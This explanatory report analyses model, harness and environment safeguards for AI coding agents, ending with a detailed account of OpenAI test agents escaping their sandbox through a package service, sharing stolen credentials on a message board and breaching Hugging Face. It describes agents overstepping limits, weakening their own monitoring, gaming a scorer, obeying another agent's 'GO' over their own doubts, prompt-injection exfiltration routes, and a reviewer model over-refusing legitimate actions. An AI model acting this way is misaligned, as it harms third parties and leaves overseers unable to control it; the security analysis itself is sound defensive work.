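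*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) later tested three products and found that the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. No reviewer could know, for instance, that "delete the old files" meant only the user's own files.

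When the researchers added the missing rules to the request, the reviewers approved only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Adding a sentence about whose files the agent may delete could therefore prevent more harm than improving the reviewer, at least when the user knows what to write.

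Even with clear rules, Codex's reviewer made some errors. It rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 30 actions a medium risk rating and a low authorisation rating, meaning the user probably hadn't authorised them. It still approved 16 of them, and nearly all of its explanations for these approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or limited.

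A harness that asks before continuing may also prevent overeager actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and Zhang, 2026) reports overeager action rates of 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 5.4–27.7% in three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways, so the confirmation prompts may not explain the whole gap.

### When the harness itself is the weak point

A harness also reads files written by strangers, and it can act on them before any check is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust its folder. In the most direct case, a developer could download a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings could contain a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the settings at startup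 and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

The model made no decision here, so neither its refusals nor a review of its tool calls could have helped. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before it reads or runs a project's settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a public record of a flaw of this kind, rates its severity 8.7 out of 10.

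Settings can also weaken later checks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's own settings cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. Otherwise, the author of a downloaded project could choose how closely the harness supervises the agent.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* objects more broadly that developers increasingly build harnesses from parts users can replace, and a layer designed to be modified can't reliably protect its own controls from modification. Checks in the harness also rely on assumptions about model behavior that become outdated as models improve. NVIDIA concludes that the harness should guide the agent and the environment should have final authority. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents weakened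 internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

NVIDIA promotes its own software for enforcing limits outside the harness, but its argument is sound for any check that an agent can edit or switch off. Auto mode forbids agents to change their own permission settings, but the classifier that enforces this rule may miss a violation. A company can do better by keeping the harness's code and settings where the agent's account can't write to them. The harness then relies on the environment, because the operating system protects the check.

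### Why keep checks in the harness?

Harness filtering is quick to change. Anthropic could strengthen auto mode against Apollo's attacks without retraining Claude or rebuilding its customers' networks. Companies can also respond to a new kind of mistake by editing the written policies that guide auto mode and auto-review, without waiting for a new model.

A classifier can also allow an action in one situation and block it in another. Sending code to a team's private project on GitHub is routine, but sending the same code to a public project could leak it. Auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it decides. A network rule that allows GitHub allows both uploads. A credential that can write only to the private project would allow only the routine one, but somebody would have to issue and maintain it.

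Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review gives up determinism for expressivity, meaning it can follow subtler rules but may not give the same answer every time. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement, though they think such a system is achievable.

Anthropic has made auto mode's rules somewhat firmer by adding "hard denies", actions the classifier is supposed to block even if the user asks for them, including sending secrets outside the company. This could help in a case like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the employee had submitted the harmful instruction, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

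### Delay, computing, interruptions and upkeep

Fixed rules and permission prompts both need little computing. However, somebody has to write the rules and revise them as tools change, and each prompt makes the agent wait until the user answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent prompts make it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

A second model avoids most of these interruptions, but each action it reviews takes extra time and computing power. Anthropic reduces both by using the slower stage only on flagged actions and by not reviewing edits inside the project, which leaves the gap that Ji and colleagues found. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2% of actions needed review because the sandbox covered the rest. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on four of its plans for the classifier's computing, and it now pays for that itself.

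Fewer interruptions may be worth much more than the cost of the computing. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, though people who already relied heavily on agents may have adopted auto mode first.

Upkeep is easy to underestimate because a better model can be a worse reviewer. Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's classifier with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because Opus refused all 197 requests to reason about a flagged action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. A company that looked only at misses would have seen a great improvement, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 legitimate actions in the prompt injection tasks.

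## What can the environment enforce, and where does it fail?

A limit in the environment still works even if an attacker misleads the model and the harness approves the action. But people have to put each limit in the right place, and products from Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft have all had gaps. If a task needs a permission, such a limit also cannot block improper uses of that permission without blocking proper ones.

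### Sandboxes and virtual machines

Programs ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or use the network. The lightest sandboxes use the kernel's features to refuse some of these requests. Containers give each program its own view of the machine's files and processes, but they share one kernel, so a bug in it affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host computer.

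Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. *Tracekit Box* runs each agent job in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. This delay hardly matters for a job that lasts several minutes, but an agent may also run many short programs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can add too much overhead to a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds, and describes a lighter sandbox meant to start in under 10 milliseconds. The sandbox shares the host's kernel, so it gives up some isolation for speed.

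Sandboxes protect only the people who use them. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM for Macs, reports that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code users have to turn on its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because required software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. A company can configure Claude Code to treat this failure as an error instead.

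### Files and network destinations

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the project folder. They can read the rest of the computer except for certain blocked folders, so users have to block any other folders where they keep credentials. Commands reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones.

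Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent needs both file and network limits. An agent that can read a private key can send it elsewhere if its network access isn't limited. Without a file limit, an agent may be able to change system files and give itself network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks or mistakes the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly, because the paid testers in Anthropic's later study caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

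This sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, and that the sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine covers those tools, servers and hooks too, but an agent with any network access may still be able to leak whatever it can read, and it can damage any code it can write to.

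File checks can fail in much the same way as address checks in SSRF cases. MLflow checked an address but not where it redirected. A shortcut in an approved folder can likewise point to a file outside it, so software has to find the file's real location before deciding whether the agent may open it. Anthropic reports this as a pitfall from building Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork lets a user share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option presumably still lets an agent overwrite a file's contents.

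### Credentials an agent can use but not read

Most agents receive passwords and keys in files or settings that their own code can read. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that such an agent can reveal a credential as well as use it. The paper proposes a broker, a program that holds the credential and makes approved requests for the agent.

The web version of Claude Code works this way with GitHub. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the branch (the line of work in a project) that the session is set up to change. The proxy then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

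A broker protects credentials even if the agent finds a way around another check. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks a broker above a locked-down network for this reason, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that an agent can't leak a secret it never sees, whatever the egress policy. But a misled agent can still misuse any action the broker will perform for it, such as deleting a project.

Narrow permissions limit those requests. Short-lived credentials also limit how long a thief can use them, a benefit listed in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Expiry helps less when the thief acts quickly, as at Capital One, where the stolen credentials were also temporary.

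### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the isolation it had built for three products. The table assumes that each boundary holds.

| Design | Overhead | What the user has to judge | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (claude.ai) | Starting a container | Nothing | The container, which has no access to the user's computer |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Low | Shell commands | The project folder |
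| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Booting a full virtual machine | Nothing | The folders the user has shared |

The server container limits damage mostly by restricting what Claude can do. The container has no lasting workspace and holds none of the user's files except those the user uploads. If it failed, Anthropic and its other customers would be at risk, so Anthropic focused most of its preparation on conventional server security.

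Claude Code's worst case depends partly on the user. A persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead the process outside the sandbox to let a command run unsandboxed. Anthropic accepted this because most Claude Code users are developers who can read shell commands. It didn't expect the same of office workers, so it originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception.

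That design proved fragile, because any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, which now runs only the code that Claude executes. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts that code. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the application now checks web fetches and file reads and writes in the shared folders. Those checks are harness filtering, and a bug in them could expose files that the original virtual machine would have kept out of reach.

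Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, except for enterprise customers, who have to turn this on. Each session gets a temporary sandbox, and all the sandbox's traffic goes through a proxy that it can't change. The sandbox can't reach private addresses or a cloud metadata service. In the earlier example of a web page that points to the metadata service, this restriction would block the sandbox's request even if the service still accepted IMDSv1.

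### Four mistakes by a Microsoft agent

Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in customers' cloud systems, after it made four mistakes that no attacker had caused. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. It could do this because its code ran on the same machine as the harness. Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a separate microVM, where it can't read or change the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a similar separation in Managed Agents, the company's service for running customers' agents.

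In another case, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent a test image to a free online text-recognition service. The prompt included an instruction not to send data out, but the network allowed the request. The rebuilt system blocks outgoing traffic unless the destination is on an allowlist.

Allowlists alone did not protect credentials, because a thief could send a stolen one to GitHub or Azure, which the agent needs to reach. Microsoft therefore gives programs in the microVM a placeholder that works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A proxy replaces it with a short-lived credential as the request leaves. The usual command-line tools work without changes, but somebody has to specify what each request may do.

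The placeholder doesn't protect secrets that the agent finds while working. During one investigation, the agent found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them, but it can only remove secrets it recognises.

Azure SRE Agent also serves people with different permissions, so it could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. A user without permission to change a system might get the agent to change it, or save an instruction in shared memory that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft now uses each person's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials the agent gets, and the agent can have fewer permissions than that person but not more.

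None of these limits would have prevented the remaining mistake, in which the agent shut down a virtual machine when it should have stopped and asked for help. Microsoft gives no error rates from before and after the rebuild, so its account is better evidence of how such mistakes happen than of how well the new design prevents them. Microsoft has also had to close further gaps, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action by another route.

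### Data that left through an approved destination

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork without escaping its virtual machine. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor documented the flaw two days after the preview launched and that the isolation problem behind it was known before Cowork existed.

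Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, the service through which software uses Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. That service also accepts file uploads, as Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A planted file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

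Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function an agent can reach there, where it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. For example, an agent that may contact GitHub to download a library may also be able to publish a company's code there. Claude Code's standard proxy checks the site's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell downloading from publishing. Companies can install a proxy that does decrypt it, but they then have to run that proxy and let it read the agent's encrypted traffic.

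Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks the account as well as the destination. A new proxy in the virtual machine allows requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, which closes a route similar to SSRF. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

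Anthropic writes that the model couldn't help in this case or in the company's phishing exercise, because there was nothing anomalous to catch. That's fair for the exercise, where the employee had submitted the harmful instruction, but it seems too strong here. The instruction came from a file, and uploading the user's documents with an unfamiliar key had nothing to do with the user's task. A model could have detected this, although Anthropic would have been unwise to rely on that.

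Even a strict egress rule covers only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic tells Cowork administrators that their network settings don't apply to web search, web fetches or MCP servers, so closing those routes requires restricting the tools separately.

### A sandbox with one route left open

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents. AWS originally advertised its "sandbox" mode as completely isolated, with no external access. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in the sandbox could still look up internet names through the domain name system (DNS), and showed that these lookups could carry data out.

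BeyondTrust reported this to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but soon rolled it back, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said the service was operating as expected because the sandbox needed DNS to reach Amazon's storage. It pointed customers who wanted complete isolation to another mode that takes more work to set up. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the route on 15 April, seven and a half months after the report.

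AWS's *Resource management* now describes the sandbox as having "limited external network access" and still lists access to Amazon's storage. So closing the route doesn't seem to have required AWS to give up storage access, which it had cited as the reason for leaving the route open.

Broad permissions made the problem more serious. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. As with Capital One's firewall, a narrower role would have left much less to steal. In the same article, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, called perimeter controls "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. AWS later closed the gap at the perimeter, which suggests a milder conclusion. The bigger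 problem for customers was that the original description gave them no reason to look for the gap.

Other agent products have had more common gaps. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tested two commercial agent products for IBM in 2025 (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). In one, the container could reach internal storage that held copies of customers' code. In the other, the container had no limits on outgoing traffic, and data from one session remained in later ones. The developers had relied on cloud systems that already ran ordinary applications, which didn't write and run new code at a stranger's request.

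*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three agents like it. All four enforced their file limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed outside input, so an attacker who took over that code could also threaten the limits. Operating systems have long separated such functions, and the researchers think the same techniques would fix many of the flaws they found.

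Anthropic draws a related lesson from its own products, where established parts such as the hypervisor and the kernel's filters held up but the proxy it had written itself failed. A company that builds an agent can get a virtual machine from a supplier, but it usually has to write its own rules about folders, destinations and accounts, and those rules deserve most of the testing.

### Isolation from security software

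Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the virtual machine Anthropic used to isolate Claude from the rest of the computer also prevented this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic at first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve later, but acknowledged that these did not replace live monitoring.

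Anthropic now lets companies run their own monitoring software inside the local virtual machine, as a beta feature on macOS and Windows. They can't do this for sessions on Anthropic's servers, but can instead stream records of tool calls, file access and approvals to their own security systems. Those records show what the agent did through its tools, but may not show everything a program did after the agent started it.

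### Proper and improper use of the same permission

The Microsoft agent that shut down a virtual machine had permission to do so. Its instructions required five safety checks first. After the third, the logging service became unavailable, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. No network rule or credential broker would have blocked the request, because the right agent sent it to the right service for an operation that was part of the job.

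A boundary can reduce this problem. Microsoft could have restricted the permission so that it covered only test machines, or made the cloud service refuse a shutdown until it had a record of all five checks. A rule like that works only if somebody has anticipated the mistake and can define it precisely. Requiring the five checks would not help if they all passed but the user had meant a different machine.

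The environment can also make mistakes easier to undo. *Sandlock* aims to hold a program's file changes until someone previews them and decides whether to keep them. Backups and version control work similarly, but none of these can recall an email or reverse a payment.

Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, asks a person to approve each change, and blocks deletions. This is safe but treats a routine restart like a dangerous one, so Microsoft is building a separate check that uses the operation, its target and the evidence for it to decide whether a person needs to approve. This check is harness filtering again, because its decision depends on the purpose of the action as well as who may perform it.

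### How much do two layers stop together?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 bad actions and a filter in the harness misses 170 of them, the same 17% miss rate that auto mode had in Anthropic's test. Suppose also, for illustration, that a boundary in the environment would stop 90% of bad actions. If the boundary is just as likely to stop the actions the filter missed as the ones it caught, it stops 153 of the 170. Together the two layers then stop all but 17 of the 1,000 bad actions, or 98.3%.

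The number of actions that pass both layers depends on whether the layers fail independently. The filter misses 170 of the 1,000 actions. If the failures are independent, the boundary allows 10% of those, or 17. If the boundary fails in the same cases as the filter, it could allow all 170, but only if its 90% block rate came from a test on a different mix of actions. If it stopped 900 of these same 1,000 actions, at most 100 could pass both layers.

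Auto mode and the boundary are unlikely to fail completely independently on overeager actions. Auto mode's misses were mostly actions that it recognised as dangerous but wrongly believed the user had approved. Many such actions use permissions that the agent needs for its work, such as permission to change a project's code, so the boundary will often allow them too. If the boundary allowed half of the 170 missed actions for that reason and stopped 90% of the others, about 94 would get through, compared with 17 if the failures were independent.

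The filter and the boundary should both miss the same action much less often when an agent tries to send credentials outside the company. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an egress rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped every upload, because such a rule doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. To measure how many bad actions would get past both layers, a company has to try the same actions against the two together, since separate tests can't measure this.

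## Which controls failed when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and the harness lacked the reviewers and monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere. The environment blocked direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the breach, but the testing continued.

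### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop them from doing dangerous hacking work. A model that refuses the tasks scores badly whatever its ability, which could lead OpenAI to underestimate the safeguards it needs before release. But without the classifiers, OpenAI relied mostly on the sandbox to contain the agents.

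Two models took part in the breach. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with fuller safeguards, had a smaller role.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way around it.

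### A service that could reach the internet

Agents in the sandbox needed to install software packages. OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, instead of connecting them to the internet. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own network, and Artifactory could download packages from outside that network.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed, but the agent found that it could leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and replied, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had succeeded with SSRF, partly by using information from the board.

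At Capital One, an outsider used a firewall to reach a metadata service inside the network, whereas OpenAI's agents were inside a network and used Artifactory to get out of one. In both cases, a trusted intermediary could reach what the requester could not, and used that access on the requester's behalf. IMDSv2 is irrelevant to this part of the incident because the agents were mostly trying to reach ordinary public websites.

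OpenAI had given Artifactory internet access only for downloading packages, but the network evidently did not restrict it to package sites. When agents regained access in July, they first reached a public bug tracker. An allowlist of package sites, enforced on Artifactory's own traffic, would have blocked that request even with the flaw in Artifactory unfixed.

Such an allowlist might not have closed every route. Some training runs were allowed to use the web through a separate service, WebCache. In late May, agents in those runs found Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository and run a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July breach. The May incident resembles the Claude Cowork leak, in which an approved destination accepted uploads as well as downloads.

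At first, the agents could post notes on the message board without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all shared Artifactory, which was not built to keep its users apart.

### Three warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

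On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The monitoring worked and the diagnosis was largely correct, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped.

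The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new copy. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. But the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the messages between agents were, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

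The new copy of Artifactory came online early on 6 July. Within two days, agents were using it to reach the internet again, and they soon had a new message board too. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the new copy still had an internet connection and undiscovered flaws. Willison (2026) counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for a later Artifactory release.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the Artifactory service.

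### Inside Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents uploaded malicious datasets, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. Flaws in that processing first exposed credentials and then let the agents run their own commands.

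Over the weekend the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from access to one worker to administrative or host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that run containers together). By 13 July they had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

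OpenAI reports that a script the agents installed on the workers sent back temporary credentials for the machine's role, taken from the instance metadata service. *Every credential was a read*, by the security company Delinea, traces the same step in Hugging Face's own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It lists reading the instance metadata and then creating a token for the machine's identity.

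OpenAI's account does not name the cloud provider or the version of the metadata service, so it is unclear whether IMDSv2 was in force. IMDSv2 probably would have made little difference, because the agents were already running code on the workers, which it is not designed to stop. A hop limit of 1 might have kept a worker in a container from getting the credentials, but it would not have stopped agents that had taken over the whole machine, as they did at least once.

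A credential's permissions determined what the agents could do with it. One GPT-5.6 agent used a machine's temporary credentials to look up that machine and the group of containers it was working in. The cluster denied the agent's requests for wider lists and for stored secrets. Other credentials gave far more access. A single stored secret held 136 keys. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes a credential, shared by several clusters, that carried full administrative rights. By Hugging Face's account, the agent had control of two clusters within a second.

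Hugging Face also had network protections around its source code, but the agents got past them by joining the company's private network with a stolen key. Like the storage service at Capital One, the network accepted valid credentials from someone who should not have had them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than 1,000 full transcripts.

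### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Its investigators had to use an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after commercial models refused. Serious alerts now page someone at Hugging Face within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

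OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, six days after the breach of Hugging Face ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the breach when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

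Responders also acted more slowly than the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took control of a machine outside their container. They had regained administrator access to Artifactory with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in its cache.

### The agents that declined

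Some agents still refused or objected, even with reduced refusals. One read the message board, described the attack as "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and a third objected because the email would go through a system the agents had broken into. A few took destructive action to stop the others from transferring private data.

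These refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents shared their findings on a board. If one agent refused to look for a credential but another found and posted it, every agent on the board could use it. On 11 July, most of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside study of the evidence left in public, reports that the agents also ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

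Messages from other agents sometimes overcame an agent's doubts. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. The effect was much like a prompt injection, except that the text came from an agent working towards a similar goal.

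OpenAI also found that its training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding systems more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had therefore weakened the model layer, in addition to the missing classifiers, and switching the classifiers back on would not have changed what the model had learned.

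The breach did not improve the agents' scores. Days earlier, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked.

### What the later tests can show

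After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. Using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce this rate to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic prompts used in research. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another.

This is useful evidence that instructions can change a model's behaviour greatly with very little effort. It does not show how many agents would still have misbehaved, because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no starting rate. Suppose the starting rate was 48%, GPT-5.6 Sol's score without product safeguards on OpenAI's later test of staying within a permitted target. One percent of that is about one agent in 200. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 100 of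 every 20,000 would still go out of bounds.

Those 100 might do much less harm than the 700 did, since most of the 700 joined an effort that others had started. But only one agent needs to find a way out and post it where the rest can read it.

OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the agents' work and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The replay shows whether the reviewer recognises an action, but not what the agent would have done after a denial. These agents found a new way through Artifactory within two days of a rebuild, so they would probably have tried something else. But blocking an early step could also have prevented many later ones, so the replay may overstate or understate the benefit.

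OpenAI doesn't report how often auto-review wrongly flagged actions that were part of the task. Agents in ExploitGym have to attack software, so much of their legitimate work looks dangerous. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything would catch most of the harmful actions, but it would also make the test impossible to run.

Third, OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so this result partly reflects how well they recognise a case it had already studied. A page also helps only if somebody then stops the run, and nobody did so on 27 June.

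Wijk and colleagues did not check any of these results, since confirming OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of their work.

OpenAI could have kept some of the safeguards on during the test without spoiling it. The classifiers had to be off because, by OpenAI's account, they would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself. But OpenAI could still have measured hacking ability with an instruction to attack only the assigned target and a reviewer that examined only attempts to reach other systems. The agents might have become more cautious in general and scored a little lower, but that seems minor compared with the breach.

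### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made changes in all three layers. Some were in place when it published its report in late August, and others were still under way.

| Layer | During the incident | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reduced refusals, and training that had sometimes rewarded going out of bounds | Graders that judge how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents |
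| Harness | A short research prompt, with no auto-review or chain-of-thought monitor | Chain-of-thought monitors for all training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; prompt and review requirements before work restarts |
| Environment | No direct internet access, but access to Artifactory | Artifactory removed from the sandbox system; sandboxes in virtual machines; two independent layers of network limits |

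The most important change in the environment is a ban on indirect internet access for high-risk work. The old rule covered the sandbox's own connection, and the agents never needed to break it. High-risk workloads may still use a service that holds saved copies of web pages if their work requires it, but that service now needs the scrutiny that Artifactory didn't get.

OpenAI also now requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had needed a reason to stop the run. Even 30 minutes could be a long time at the speeds seen on 19 July. OpenAI is building tools to stop a test across the whole company, and eventually to stop it automatically if nobody responds.

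After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Isolation failure or warning shot?

Several security writers see the breach as an ordinary failure of access control. trackr.live points out that after the first flaw, nearly every step inside Hugging Face used credentials that its systems were built to accept or permissions they had already granted. Delinea divides the escalation into twelve steps, ten of which involved only reading a credential. On this view, Hugging Face needed narrower roles and fewer readable secrets, as Capital One did seven years earlier, and whether the attacker was human or a group of AI agents makes little difference.

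That is a good guide to what Hugging Face should fix, and the cluster that refused the GPT-5.6 agent is evidence that such limits still work. It explains less about what failed at OpenAI, where the agents had to find unknown flaws in Artifactory to get out. OpenAI could have limited Artifactory's connections without knowing about those flaws. But it would have had to do the same for every service the agents could reach, because thousands of them were spending long periods looking for one it had missed.

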